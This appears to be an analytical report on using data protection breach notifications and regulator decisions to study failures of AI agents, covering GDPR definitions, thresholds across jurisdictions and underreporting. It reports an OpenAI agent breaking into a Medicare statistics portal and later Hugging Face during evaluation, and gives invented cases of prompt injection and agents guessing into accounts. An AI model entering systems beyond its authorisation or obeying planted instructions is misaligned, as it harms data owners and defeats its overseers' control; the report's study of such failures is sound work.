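# Data protection breach records as evidence about failures of deployed AI agents

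## What breach records are and what they could say about AI agents

Data protection breach records are the documents that organisations and public authorities write when personal data leak, disappear or change without authorisation. The two main kinds are breach notifications and decisions. An organisation sends a breach notification to a regulator, a public authority that enforces data protection law. A decision is a finding, order or fine that the regulator publishes after an investigation. In the EU, both rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016. Other countries have similar duties. In the United States, for example, many state attorneys general receive breach notices and count as regulators for this purpose.

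AI agents now work with the kinds of personal data that breach records cover. An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal through several steps, using tools such as email, databases or a browser. Researchers can watch agents fail in laboratory evaluations, which test them on set tasks in a controlled environment, but these tests cannot show how often agents make the same mistakes with real patients' files. Breach records might fill some of that gap, because they concern events outside the laboratory and the law requires organisations in almost every sector to write them. But nobody designed them for studying AI, and whether they can provide systematic evidence about agents depends on what the law counts as a breach, who writes the record and why, and how many failures never appear in records that outsiders can read.

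### What counts as a personal data breach

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. Under Article 4(12), a personal data breach is a security failure that results in someone seeing or obtaining personal data without authorisation, or in the "accidental or unlawful" loss, alteration or destruction of the data. An agent that wipes a folder of engineering drawings may have caused an expensive security incident, but not a personal data breach, because the drawings are not personal data.

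The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, sorts breaches into three types in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A confidentiality breach is unauthorised or accidental disclosure of personal data, or access to it, as when an agent emails the salary list to the whole company. An integrity breach is unauthorised or accidental alteration of the data, as when an agent overwrites the allergy entries in patient files with guesses. An availability breach is loss of access to the data or its destruction, as when an agent deletes a clinic's appointment book.

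A single incident can involve more than one form of breach. The EDPB's example is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files until it pays. A backup may restore access within hours, but if the intruder also read the files, there is a confidentiality breach as well. Even a temporary loss of access counts as a breach, unless it comes from planned maintenance.

The definition of a personal data breach does not require an attacker. The word "accidental" suggests this, and the EDPB adds in a footnote that security incidents include "incidents from internal processing that breach security principles". Breach records can therefore include cases where an organisation's own AI agent causes a breach while following an employee's ordinary instruction, without any attack.

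The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, received 477 breach notifications through its online form in June 2026. AEPD (2026) counted 418 of these as confidentiality breaches, 108 as availability breaches and 20 as integrity breaches, with some notifications in more than one group. The small integrity figure may mean that wrongly altered data are rare, or that people seldom notice them because a changed date of birth, unlike a misdirected email, has no recipient who can complain. The second possibility matters for agents with permission to edit records, because their errors could also go unnoticed.

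### Who writes the records, and why

The duty to notify falls on the controller, the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. A processor is a supplier that handles the data on the controller's behalf, such as a payroll bureau or, in many cases, a company that runs an AI agent for its customers. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay, but does not have to judge the risk first. The controller judges the risk and decides whether it must notify the regulator.

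A notification is an emergency measure, due where feasible within 72 hours of the controller becoming aware of the breach. According to the EDPB, the aim is to make controllers act promptly, contain the damage and get advice, including on whether to warn the people concerned. The minimum contents suit that aim: the nature of the breach, with rough numbers of people and records; a contact point; the likely consequences; and the measures the controller has taken or proposes. The list does not include the software involved or the reason it behaved as it did. A common European template, which the EDPB adopted in draft in June 2026, also covers the duration of the breach and the protection in place at the time, as the law firm Matheson explains in *EDPB adopt draft data breach notification template* (2026).

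Controllers often lack the full facts within 72 hours, especially where they need a forensic investigation, so the GDPR lets them send information in phases. They can also withdraw a notification. In an EDPB example, a company reports the loss of a USB key containing customer data and later finds it misfiled on its own premises. The company faces no penalty for the false alarm. A notification is therefore an early account by the party whose security failed, and occasionally it describes a breach that never happened.

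The number of notifications can also differ from the number of failures. When an incident at a processor affects many controllers, each of them may have to notify. The AEPD received 788 notifications in March 2026, up from 288 in February, and its *Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026) highlights an incident at a single processor that caused breaches at many controllers. The increase therefore does not mean that security failures nearly tripled. Conversely, a controller may combine several similar breaches into one notification if they affect the same type of data in the same way within a short time. Both effects matter for agents, since one supplier can run the same agent for hundreds of customers and an agent can repeat the same mistake many times within hours.

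Regulators write decisions to enforce the law, which can mean a reprimand, a fine or a ban on some use of the data. The investigation behind a decision may begin with a notification or with a complaint from a member of the public. Under the European Union's regulation, a binding measure should be in writing and give reasons, and the party it is addressed to can challenge it in court. A decision can therefore contain a reasoned account of what went wrong from someone other than the organisation responsible, which a notification usually lacks.

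Regulators investigate very few of the breaches reported to them. The EDPB points out that a breach does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law, so a regulator may read a notification and close the file. Spain's regulator received 2,765 notifications in 2025 and referred 11 for investigation, about one in 250, according to apd.cat's *2,765 data breaches reported in Spain in 2025*. The agency says its focus is not on punishing those who report. That policy probably encourages honest notification, but it also means that the only account of most breaches is the controller's own.

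### What an agent is, and when it fails

In official definitions, an AI agent works towards a goal. The AEPD's *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026) describes an AI system that uses language models to fulfil an objective. The law firm Andersen (2026) reports that the definition from Singapore's media development authority emphasises planning several steps towards a goal.

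If someone asks a plain chatbot to move an appointment to Friday, it explains how to reschedule. An agent given the same request opens the calendar, writes to the clinic, reads the reply and changes the entry. A chatbot can reveal only what people have typed or loaded into it, but an agent holds permissions, perhaps to a whole mailbox or customer database, and its mistakes take effect without a person carrying them out.

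The line between chatbots and agents is blurred in practice. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the AEPD attributes six traits to agents: autonomy, perception of the environment, action, proactivity, planning, and memory. An agent may have each trait to a greater or lesser degree, and many products that people call chatbots now search the web and remember earlier conversations. A workable test for sorting breach records is whether the system could act through a tool by itself, because a company's label for its product is little help.

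An agent failure is an event in which an agent's own action, or its manipulation by someone else, has an effect that its deployer did not intend or had no right to cause. The deployer is the person or organisation that put the agent to work. The phrase "had no right to cause" covers cases where the deployer acts in good faith, or at least without criminal intent, but the agent oversteps. For example, if a firm asks for a list of supplier addresses and the agent takes them from a system the firm has no permission to enter, the agent has failed even if the firm is pleased with the list. The definition excludes a burglar's agent that breaks in on the burglar's orders, because the agent worked as directed and the burglar is at fault.

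### Five roles for AI in a breach

"AI was involved" can describe very different events, so a study of breach records has to code the role that AI played. The table lists five roles that cover these events, with invented examples.

| Role of the AI | Example | Agent failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's tool | A thief tells an agent to find a way into a shop's customer database, and it finds one. | No |
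| Own agent errs | A clinic's agent sends one patient's test results to another patient with the same surname. | Yes |
| Own agent or its connections exploited | A stranger hides instructions in an email, and a law firm's agent obeys them and forwards client files. | Yes, if the attacker steered the agent |
| Outside agent intrudes | A company asks its agent for a list of dentists, and the agent guesses its way into a dental association's member accounts. | Yes |
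| Staff paste data | A manager pastes employees' sick notes into a public chatbot to get a summary. | No |

In September 2026, the AEPD announced the first notification it had received of an agent-run breach, in *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*. The agent in that case was the attacker's tool. The case is therefore evidence about misuse, and counting it among agents that went wrong would confuse two problems with different remedies. It may still interest people who study AI safety, since a model with better safeguards might have refused the job.

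The law firm's email in the table is an example of prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. More simply, attackers can steal the passwords or digital keys the agent uses to reach a mailbox or database, and get in without touching the agent. Breach records may not show which happened, so it makes sense to code both under one role. However, only prompt injection is an agent failure; stealing the keys is ordinary credential theft, though it would not have happened in that form if the organisation had never connected an agent to its data.

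An intrusion by an outside agent is harder to recognise than the table suggests. The dental association has to notify the breach, but it can see only a break-in in its logs, not the instruction the agent received. The traces could be identical whether a thief ordered the attack or a company merely wanted a list of dentists. Only another organisation's files would show whether the break-in was an attack or an agent failure.

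When staff paste data into an AI tool, they disclose it and the tool only receives it. If the tool then takes a further action of its own, such as posting a summary of the data to a shared channel, the incident is coded as an agent error, provided that the organisation had deployed the tool.

### From a failure to a usable record

Five things must happen before an outside researcher can learn about an AI agent's failure from breach records. Someone must detect the failure. It must be notifiable, which means that it is a personal data breach and passes the notification threshold, the level of risk or harm above which the law requires a report. The controller must then report it; failure to do so is underreporting. The notification must make the failure identifiable as an agent case, because "email sent to wrong recipient" could also describe a person's mistake. Finally, the regulator must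 publish the record, or enough of it to identify the case.

The chance that a failure ends up in a usable record is the product of the five:

P(usable record) = P(detected) × P(notifiable) × P(notified) × P(identifiable) × P(published)

Each chance applies only to the failures that passed the step before, so the multiplication does not assume that the steps are independent. With invented numbers, chosen only to show the arithmetic:

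0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006

Suppose that people detect 500 out of 1,000 agent failures. Of those, 200 are notifiable, and controllers notify 100. Thirty of the notifications make it clear that an agent took part, and regulators publish 6 of these. None of these steps is far-fetched, yet the published records omit 994 of the 1,000 failures. Regulators have more evidence than the public because they can use all 30 notifications.

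It is hard to work backwards from 6 published cases to the number of failures behind them, because the estimate depends on the guess made at each step of the chain. If detection rises to 0.8 and identifiability to 0.6, which are also invented values, the product becomes 0.0192, and the same 6 records point to about 310 failures instead of 1,000.

The chances also differ between kinds of failure, which causes coverage bias, a systematic difference between the failures in the records and all the failures that happen. Suppose two kinds of failure each happen 1,000 times. Organisations detect 90 per cent of the first kind, perhaps because the attacker sends an extortion note, and 30 per cent of the second, in which an agent copies too much data into a file. If the other four numbers stay the same, the records will hold about 11 cases of the first kind and 4 of the second. A reader who took the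 records at face value would conclude that successful attacks on agents are three times as common as agents' own errors, when the two are equally common.

Even a complete set of breach records would give the number of failures but not the failure rate, because breach notifications don't include the number of tasks that went well. If published cases doubled in a year while agent use tripled, and the same share of failures led to published cases, agents would have become a third less likely to fail per task.

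## Which agent failures the law requires anyone to notify

Most of the steps between an agent failure and a published record depend on how careful and honest people are, but the notification threshold is set by law. Even a controller that reports everything the law requires will leave out failures below that threshold, which limits what anyone can learn about agents from breach records.

In the EU, Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to notify its regulator of a personal data breach unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. To apply this rule to an agent failure, a controller has to work out whether the failure affected personal data, whether security failed, who must report, when the notification period began, and how much risk there was.

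### Personal data and a breach of security

EU law defines personal data broadly. For example, a membership number without a name is personal data for a gym that can look up the member. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition, under which data would not always count as personal just because someone could identify a person from it. National governments rejected that change, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

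A data breach can occur even if no outsider sees the data. The EDPB's guidelines count data as lost if they still exist but the controller can no longer access them, for example because it encrypted its only copy and no longer has the key. An agent could cause such a breach by deleting the key while clearing out old credentials.

Wrong data are harder to classify. An agent that overwrites a correct date of birth causes an integrity breach, but one that invents a date for a new customer alters no existing entry. The invented date probably violates the GDPR's separate rule on accuracy without being a breach. Language models are known for making things up, so this distinction could keep a typical agent error out of the records.

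A notifiable breach must also involve a failure of security, so breaking some other data protection rule is not enough. If an agent keeps customer files for years longer than it should and nobody gains unauthorised access to them, the controller has broken the law but has no breach to notify.

### Who has to notify

An AI agent has no legal personality and cannot be a controller. The controller is usually the company that deployed the agent. The supplier that runs the agent is normally a processor, and it may use further processors, such as the company that hosts the language model.

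News of a failure therefore has to pass from one company to the next until it reaches the controller. The GDPR requires a processor to tell its controller "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours. The EDPB recommends a prompt first message, with details to follow, and regards the controller as aware once the processor has informed it. If the model host takes four days to tell the agent's supplier, and the supplier takes three more to tell a customer, the customer's 72 hours may begin a week after the host noticed the problem. A processor can send the notification itself if the controller has authorised it to, but the controller stays legally responsible.

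The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity, so a man whose personal agent forwards his sister's medical letter to the wrong contact is not a controller and does not have to report the mistake. The company that supplies the agent may have its own duties, for instance if a flaw in its security caused the mistake. If an agent breaks into another organization's database, Article 33 does not require the company that sent the agent to report the intrusion.

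### When a controller becomes "aware"

The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach. According to the EDPB, a controller is aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. Before then, it may investigate for a short time without the 72 hours starting.

Suppose an agent emails a customer's file to a stranger on Friday evening. On Monday at nine the stranger complains and attaches the email. That is clear evidence of a breach, so the company is now aware of it and has until Thursday at nine to report it. If the stranger instead writes only that some odd papers have arrived, staff may first check what happened. If they find the misdirected email at four that afternoon, the deadline is Thursday at four.

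The agent's log, however, has contained the wrong address since Friday. A company can hardly be certain of something in a log that nobody has read. But the GDPR also calls for controllers to have measures that establish immediately whether a breach has occurred, and the EDPB suggests software that analyses logs and raises alerts. A controller that doesn't act on an alert in time may have failed in its duty to notify. The EDPB's guidelines predate the spread of AI agents and do not discuss an agent that reports its own mistake in a daily summary. The most natural reading is that such a summary is an initial alert, which the company has to follow up.

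US health law is stricter about breaches that an organization fails to notice. Under the rules that implement the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital or insurer is treated as having discovered a breach on the first day it knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. The time limit for notification could therefore start when a log records the breach, even if nobody reads the log.

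A breach notification from March may describe something an agent did the previous autumn, with a model that the supplier has since replaced. Unless the record also gives the date of the failure, researchers cannot use it to tell whether newer models make fewer mistakes.

### How much risk is enough

The European threshold for notification is low. The controller must notify unless a risk is *unlikely*, and the EDPB advises notifying when in doubt. Failing to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

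Controllers weigh how likely harm is and how bad it would be. They consider the sensitivity of the data, the number of people affected, how easily someone could identify them, and who received the information. The same technical fault can require notification in one case and not in another. In the EDPB's examples, a hospital that loses access to critical patient data may have to cancel operations, which puts lives at risk, while a media company that cannot send its newsletter for several hours is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

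Encryption can also take a breach below the notification threshold. As the lawyer Peter Craddock (2026), in *Comments on the EDPB Template [2026] for personal data breach notification*, points out, the EDPB's own guidelines accept that a breach of properly encrypted data may not need to be notified if there is a backup and outsiders cannot read the data. This exemption will seldom apply to an agent's own errors, because an agent has to read data to work with it, and what it sends to the wrong person is therefore usually plain text.

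If the breach is likely to result in a *high* risk, Article 34 of the GDPR also requires the controller to tell the people affected without undue delay. The controller is exempt in some cases, for example if it has acted in time to remove the high risk.

Article 33(5) requires controllers to document every personal data breach, even one below the notification threshold, including its effects and what they did about it. Regulators may ask to see the documentation. For research on agents, these internal registers would be more valuable than the notifications, because they should include the many small mistakes that did little harm. But controllers do not have to publish them, or send them to regulators unless asked.

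### Thresholds in other countries

The UK kept the GDPR's notification test when it left the EU. Other countries' tests differ in which events they cover and how serious a breach has to be to require notification.

| Jurisdiction | Events covered | When the regulator must get a notice | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK | Destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure or access | Unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible |
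| Australia | Unauthorised access or disclosure, or a loss likely to lead to either | If serious harm to someone is likely | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspicion |
| California | Unauthorised acquisition of listed types of data | If the business has to tell more than 500 residents | 15 days after telling them |
| New York | Unauthorised access to listed types of data, or their acquisition | If the business has to tell any resident | With the notice to residents, due within 30 days of discovery |
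| Texas | Unauthorised acquisition of listed types of data | If the breach affects at least 250 residents | 30 days |
| US health law (HIPAA) | Acquisition, access, use or disclosure that the privacy rules do not permit | Unless there is a low probability that the data were compromised | 60 days from discovery for 500 people or more; otherwise 60 days after the end of the year |
| Singapore | Unauthorised access, collection, use, disclosure, copying, modification or disposal, and some losses of devices | If significant harm is likely, or the breach affects 500 people or more | 3 days after the organisation concludes that it must notify |

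The state laws in the table protect listed types of data, typically a name together with information such as a social security number, a driving licence number or medical information. A file with a customer's name, address and complaints about the service would be personal data in Europe, but its disclosure would not require notification under California's law.

In Australia, a business can avoid the duty to notify by acting quickly. If an agent sends a file to a stranger and the business gets the stranger to delete it before serious harm becomes likely, the business no longer has to report it. This makes sense for the person whose data was in the file, but it leaves researchers without a notification to study, even though the agent's mistake was the same.

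The numerical thresholds raise a problem fairly specific to agents. A clerk who puts the wrong letter in an envelope usually does it once, but an agent with a faulty rule for matching names may email 600 files to 600 wrong people over a month, one at a time. California counts the residents affected by "a single breach", so the business must notify the state's attorney general if the 600 emails count as one breach, but not if they count as 600. Their common cause is a reason to treat them as one, but a business that has never traced the emails back to the agent will not know they share a cause.

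The 500-person threshold matters even more in US health care because it determines which breaches are made public. The Department of Health and Human Services publishes a list of breaches that affect 500 people or more. Hospitals and insurers report smaller breaches to the department once a year, and these do not appear on the list. If a hospital's agent exposes 499 patients' records, the department will receive a report, but outside researchers will probably never learn of it.

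All three state laws also exempt data that "an employee or agent" of a business acquires in good faith for the business's purposes, provided the data are not passed on. The legislators used "agent" to mean a person or company that acts for another. A business whose software has read more data than it should would surely claim the exemption, but it is unclear whether the claim would succeed.

### The proposal to raise the European threshold

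The EU may soon require far fewer breach notifications. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that would amend several digital laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)* (2025) summarises its aims. Controllers would have to notify regulators only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* explains, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

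That would raise the threshold for notifying regulators to the existing one for notifying the people affected. Breaches between "some risk" and "high risk" would be recorded only in the controllers' internal registers. A misdirected file about one person will often fall into that band, as will many of the errors agents make in ordinary office work. The remaining notifications would describe more serious harm, but researchers could no longer use them to spot a common fault while its consequences are still small.

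The case for the change is mostly about workload. Craddock argues that regulators are already short of resources and that reports of incidents below the threshold add to the strain. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a slide deck from the privacy association IAPP, lists the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor as supporters of the higher threshold and the longer deadline. So the regulators who would lose the information do not seem to think they need it, at least for supervision.

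The Commission also wanted a single portal where organisations could report an incident once for several laws. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA would run it. White reports that national governments oppose an EU portal and want an entry point in each country instead. One portal with one form would have helped researchers, because it could have linked a data breach to the cybersecurity report on the same event.

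None of this was law in December 2026. The Council of the European Union announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October that national governments had agreed their negotiating position, but talks between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* noted that the draft report by the two committees in charge left some issues open because political groups disagreed. On 7 December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's negotiations had paused after a split within its largest group, the EPP. According to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), EU leaders had asked for a deal on all pending simplification packages before the end of 2026, which looks out of reach with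 Parliament's talks on hold.

For now, the existing threshold and 72-hour deadline apply. If the change passes, European notifications will probably fall sharply on the day it takes effect, and anyone who plots agent cases over time will need to mark that date.

### Five agent failures put to the test

Suppose a gym chain with thousands of members operates in every jurisdiction in the table below and gives an agent access to its membership database, email and source code. Five things go wrong. HIPAA does not normally apply to gyms, so the column on US health law assumes that each failure happened at a chain of clinics instead.

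| Failure | EU and UK | Australia | Three US states | US health law | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails one member's file to another | Yes | Only if serious harm is likely | New York probably; California and Texas no | Yes, in the yearly report | Probably |
| Deletes the member database; staff restore it from a backup within three hours | No, internal register only | No | No | No | Possibly |
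| Leaks source code without personal data | No | No | No | No | No |
| Makes an unfair decision within its permissions | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tries to email a file, but a filter blocks it | No | No | No | No | No |

The emailed gym file contains a name, a bank account number and notes on a knee operation. The EDPB's Guidelines 01/2021 offer a model for judging such cases by applying the notification rules to 18 invented breaches, as JD Supra's *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final* describes. In one, a shop mixes up the packing slips for two pairs of shoes. The EDPB sees little risk and requires only an entry in the internal register. In another, a public employment office accidentally emails the details of more than 60,000 jobseekers, including social security numbers, and has to notify both the regulator and the people affected. The gym file concerns only one person, but revealing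 health and bank details to a stranger is worse than revealing a shoe order, so the chain should notify.

In California the gym would have to tell the member, because the file combines a name with medical information, but one resident is too few to require a report to the attorney general. New York has no such minimum, but it exempts accidental disclosures by authorised persons if the business reasonably concludes that misuse or harm is unlikely, which again raises the question of whether software can be an authorised person. Singapore's law would presume significant harm because the file combines the name with a bank account number.

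The gym's deleted database is an availability breach in Europe, even with a backup. The EDPB's hypothetical cases include two ransomware attacks with different outcomes. In one, a small manufacturer restores its data from a backup within hours, with no effect on its daily business, and does not have to notify. In the other, a farming company without an electronic backup needs five working days to rebuild its data from paper, which delays customers' orders, and it has to notify. The gym's case resembles the manufacturer's, but notification might be required if the backup had been a month old, or if a clinic had lost the day's medication lists for those three hours.

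Outside Europe, the deletion mostly doesn't count as a breach. The Australian and American rules in the table don't require notification, because nobody acquired, saw or received the data. Singapore's definition includes unauthorised disposal, and the database holds more than 500 people's data, so the chain would at least have to consider notifying.

Leaked source code is the clearest case, provided it contains no personal data. Code repositories often hold developers' names and email addresses, and sometimes real customer records used for testing. If the leaked code includes the password to the membership database, the gym must find out whether anyone has used it, because a breach may have followed the leak.

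For the unfair decision, suppose the agent decides which members may pay in instalments and turns down almost everyone over 60. It is allowed to use the data, and the task is one it is supposed to do. Its refusals may violate the GDPR's fairness principle, its rules on automated decisions, or discrimination law, but there is no breach to notify because the data are intact and nobody unauthorised has seen them. A member can complain, and the regulator may eventually issue a decision.

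The blocked email is a near miss. No breach occurred, so the company does not have to record it even in its internal register, unless the agent had already opened records it had no right to see. Unauthorised access can be a breach even if nothing leaves the company. For safety purposes, a near miss is about as informative as the failure itself, because the agent behaved the same way in both cases and only the filter changed the outcome.

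### When an authorised agent uses data wrongly

It is hardest to tell whether an agent's failure is a personal data breach when the failure falls somewhere between a misdirected email and an unfair decision. For example, an employer might give an agent access to sickness records so that it can plan cover for absent staff. A manager later asks the agent to suggest candidates for promotion, and it uses the records to mark down people who have been ill. The agent had permission to open the records, but not for this purpose.

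The EDPB gives some support for saying yes. It writes that unauthorised or unlawful processing may include "any other form of processing which violates the GDPR", which would certainly cover the promotion list. In one of its 18 invented cases, an employee who is about to leave copies business data from the company's database. The employee's login gives access only for the purposes of the job, and the EDPB treats the copying as a breach that the company must notify. There seems to be little reason to treat an agent's access differently.

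The GDPR's wording weighs against counting every unlawful use of personal data as a breach. The definition in Article 4(12) requires a breach of security and does not mention use. Just after its broad remark about unlawful processing, the EDPB says that a breach is a type of security incident. And if every unlawful use were a breach, a company would have to report its own unlawful marketing campaign within 72 hours, which nobody seems to expect.

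The narrower reading is more convincing for the promotion list if the agent used only records it already had open for its proper work. It is less convincing if the agent fetched the records for the new task against the employer's instructions, since that resembles the employee who copies the database. In practice, the agent may not have broken a clear rule, because people tell agents to "find the best candidates" and let them decide which files to open.

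Other laws treat the same facts differently. HIPAA's definition of a breach includes impermissible *use*, so a hospital whose agent misused patient records would have to assess the event as a possible breach. An exception could apply if the use was unintentional, in good faith and within the scope of authority of someone working for the hospital, though that exception too was written with people in mind. Singapore's definition also includes unauthorised use, but a breach confined to unauthorised use within an organisation is not notifiable.

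### Failures that are missing by law

If controllers report only half of the breaches they should, a researcher who knows this can double the count. No such correction is possible for failures that are never notifiable, because the law would not require notification of them even if controllers detected more failures and reported more honestly.

In every jurisdiction compared here, this applies to damage that does not affect personal data, such as deleted code or a ruinous order for office chairs. It applies to near misses, and to bad decisions that an agent makes with data it is allowed to use. The size of the harm makes no difference. An agent that reads a patient's file correctly and then recommends a dangerous dose could do more damage than a thousand misdirected emails, and there would still be no personal data breach. (The EU's AI Act has a separate reporting duty for serious incidents.)

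Other failures are missing from the records only in some places. European law covers deleted and altered data, while the Australian and American rules above largely do not. If European records one day include many cases of agents wiping databases and American records include none, the most likely explanation will be this difference in law. Mistakes that affect one person at a time can reach a regulator in Dublin or New York but not in Texas.

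Some failures below the threshold still enter the records because controllers report them as a precaution. Craddock expects the EDPB's draft form to encourage this, since it doesn't indicate when a report is unnecessary. The extra reports are useful to researchers, but they come from cautious organisations, so they reflect differences in caution more than differences in which agents fail.

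## Breaches that are reported late or never

Even when the law requires a notification, somebody has to notice the breach, recognise that it must be reported and send the form. Underreporting is hard to measure because unreported breaches don't appear in the notification records, so an estimate has to compare those records with another source on the same events, such as an organisation's internal files or complaints from the public. In a confidential survey, managers can say whether they reported the breaches they know about, but not whether they missed any.

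### Internal files, tips and a late regulator

Auditors can get better evidence than survey researchers because they can read an organisation's files. In *Managing the Privacy of Client Information in Services Australia* (2025), the Australian National Audit Office counted 6,042 privacy incidents in the three years to June 2025 at the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agency reported 50 notifiable breaches to the privacy regulator, the OAIC, in the second of those years and 89 in the third. Even if it had also reported 89 in the first year, the total would be fewer than 4 per cent of its incidents.

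Most of the other 96 per cent may have fallen well short of Australia's reporting threshold, which is likely serious harm, so the gap doesn't mean the agency hid them. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that 82 of the agency's notifiable breaches in 2024–25 came from malicious or criminal actions, mostly cases where customers gave their login details to someone impersonating the agency. Staff mistakes and system faults can therefore explain only about seven of that year's 89 reports. If an AI agent were making clerical errors at Services Australia, those errors would probably end up among the thousands of internal incidents and never reach the OAIC.

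The audit provides firmer evidence on lateness. Australian law gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach, and Services Australia missed that limit in both 2022–23 and 2023–24. According to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, the agency processed only 27 per cent of confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. However, the record of one large public body provides little evidence about private companies that no public auditor examines.

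The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, uses tips and press reports to check whether organisations have reported breaches and informed the victims properly. It received 1,376 tips in 2025 from people who had discovered a breach or fallen victim to one, according to its *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026). Some tips concern leaks that are still open, such as a web page where anyone can read a list of customers' orders.

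The Dutch regulator does not say how many of the breaches in these tips had gone unreported, and that number would measure underreporting. If every tip had revealed a different unreported breach, the tips would have added 3.5 per cent to the Dutch total. The real addition must be smaller, because many people write about the same event. For example, the regulator received about 600 complaints, tips and calls in one quarter after hackers stole data from a laboratory that analysed cervical cancer screening tests.

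Regulators can also report their own breaches late. On 2 April 2025 Spain's AEPD sent a document containing other people's names, identity numbers and signatures to the wrong person, who told the agency the same day. The agency notified the breach on 9 September, 160 days later. The GDPR's normal limit is 72 hours. apd.cat's *The AEPD notified a breach five months after learning about it* (2026) explains that the agency at first refused to reveal the notification date, which became public only because someone complained to Spain's transparency council. An AI agent that attaches the wrong file would cause the same kind of breach, and outsiders could not tell whether it was reported on time without knowing both when the organisation learned of it and when it notified the breach.

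### Why the Dutch notify so much more than the Spanish

Breach notifications per person differ widely between EU countries, even though the GDPR applies the same notification test in all of them. The Netherlands recorded 39,407 notified breaches in 2025. France received 6,167 notifications, according to Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*, and Spain's AEPD received 2,765. The rates below use populations of about 18.0 million for the Netherlands, 68.6 million for France and 49.1 million for Spain.

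| Country | Total in 2025 | Per million people | Attacks per million | Everything else per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 39,407 | 2,190 | 135 | 2,050 |
| France | 6,167 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Spain | 2,765 | 56 | 34 | 22 |

The split between attacks and other breaches is rough. The Dutch regulator counted 2,428 breaches from cyberattacks, and hacking accounted for half of the French notifications. The Spanish figure covers only December, when 153 of the 252 notifications sent through the online form described a malicious breach, a category that can include insiders as well as hackers.

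Even so, separating attacks from other breaches shows where the difference lies. The overall Dutch rate is about 39 times the Spanish one. For attacks it is only about four times as high, which could partly reflect real differences in how often criminals succeed. For all other breaches it is more than 90 times as high, and it is hard to believe that Dutch offices make mistakes such as putting the wrong letter in an envelope that much more often than Spanish ones.

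Organisations that send a lot of post account for much of the Dutch total. Misdirected letters made up 25,189 of the breaches, or 64 per cent, and financial companies reported 13,506 breaches of all kinds. But removing every misdirected letter from the Dutch figures and none from the Spanish still leaves the Dutch rate about 14 times as high.

Since 2024 the Dutch regulator has also let more organisations report several breaches at once, usually misdirected letters, and the Dutch total rose from 25,694 in 2023 to 37,839 in 2024. This change can't explain much of the gap between the Netherlands and Spain either, because the Dutch rate was already more than 30 times the Spanish rate in 2023.

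An attack on one supplier can distort a year's count of breach notifications. In 2024, an attack on AddComm, a Dutch company that handles customer communications for other organisations, led to 5,407 notifications. The Dutch regulator lists no comparable event for 2025. Spain's surge in early 2026 also involved a single processor.

Counting methods also differ. In December, 52 of Spain's 252 form notifications were updates to earlier ones, so the number of separate Spanish breaches is probably lower than 2,765. But the AEPD's total excludes notifications from public bodies in Catalonia, the Basque Country and Andalusia, which have their own regulators. Even if those notifications doubled the Spanish figure, the Dutch rate would still be about 20 times the Spanish rate. The Dutch regulator's annual report originally gave 44,374 breaches, and a correction later removed about 5,000.

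That leaves reporting culture as the most likely explanation for most of the gap, although nobody has measured it directly here. Dutch organisations have had a general duty to notify since 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, and large ones may have made notification routine. Spanish organisations may be leaving out breaches they should notify, or Dutch ones may be reporting letters that put nobody at risk. Probably both happen, so the ratio can't be used to measure Spanish underreporting.

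An agent that emails a file to the wrong person makes the kind of mistake that these countries differ most in reporting. If such errors appear mainly in Dutch records, that will reflect Dutch reporting habits more than how Dutch agents perform. Attacks on agents should be easier to compare between countries.

### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

The best-documented agent failure of 2026 seems to have produced no breach notification. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a live government statistics portal run by Services Australia. No customer had deployed the agent. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the event in "internal training and evaluation", and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

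OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, at around four or five in the morning of 19 June, Australian eastern time, it entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public files. (The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, later gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

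The material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, an OpenAI spokesperson said in ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). The agent also read parts of the portal's program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or passwords.

Nobody at Services Australia noticed the Medicare incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI began searching its old training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. The search turned up the Medicare incident, which OpenAI's security team had documented by 12 August.

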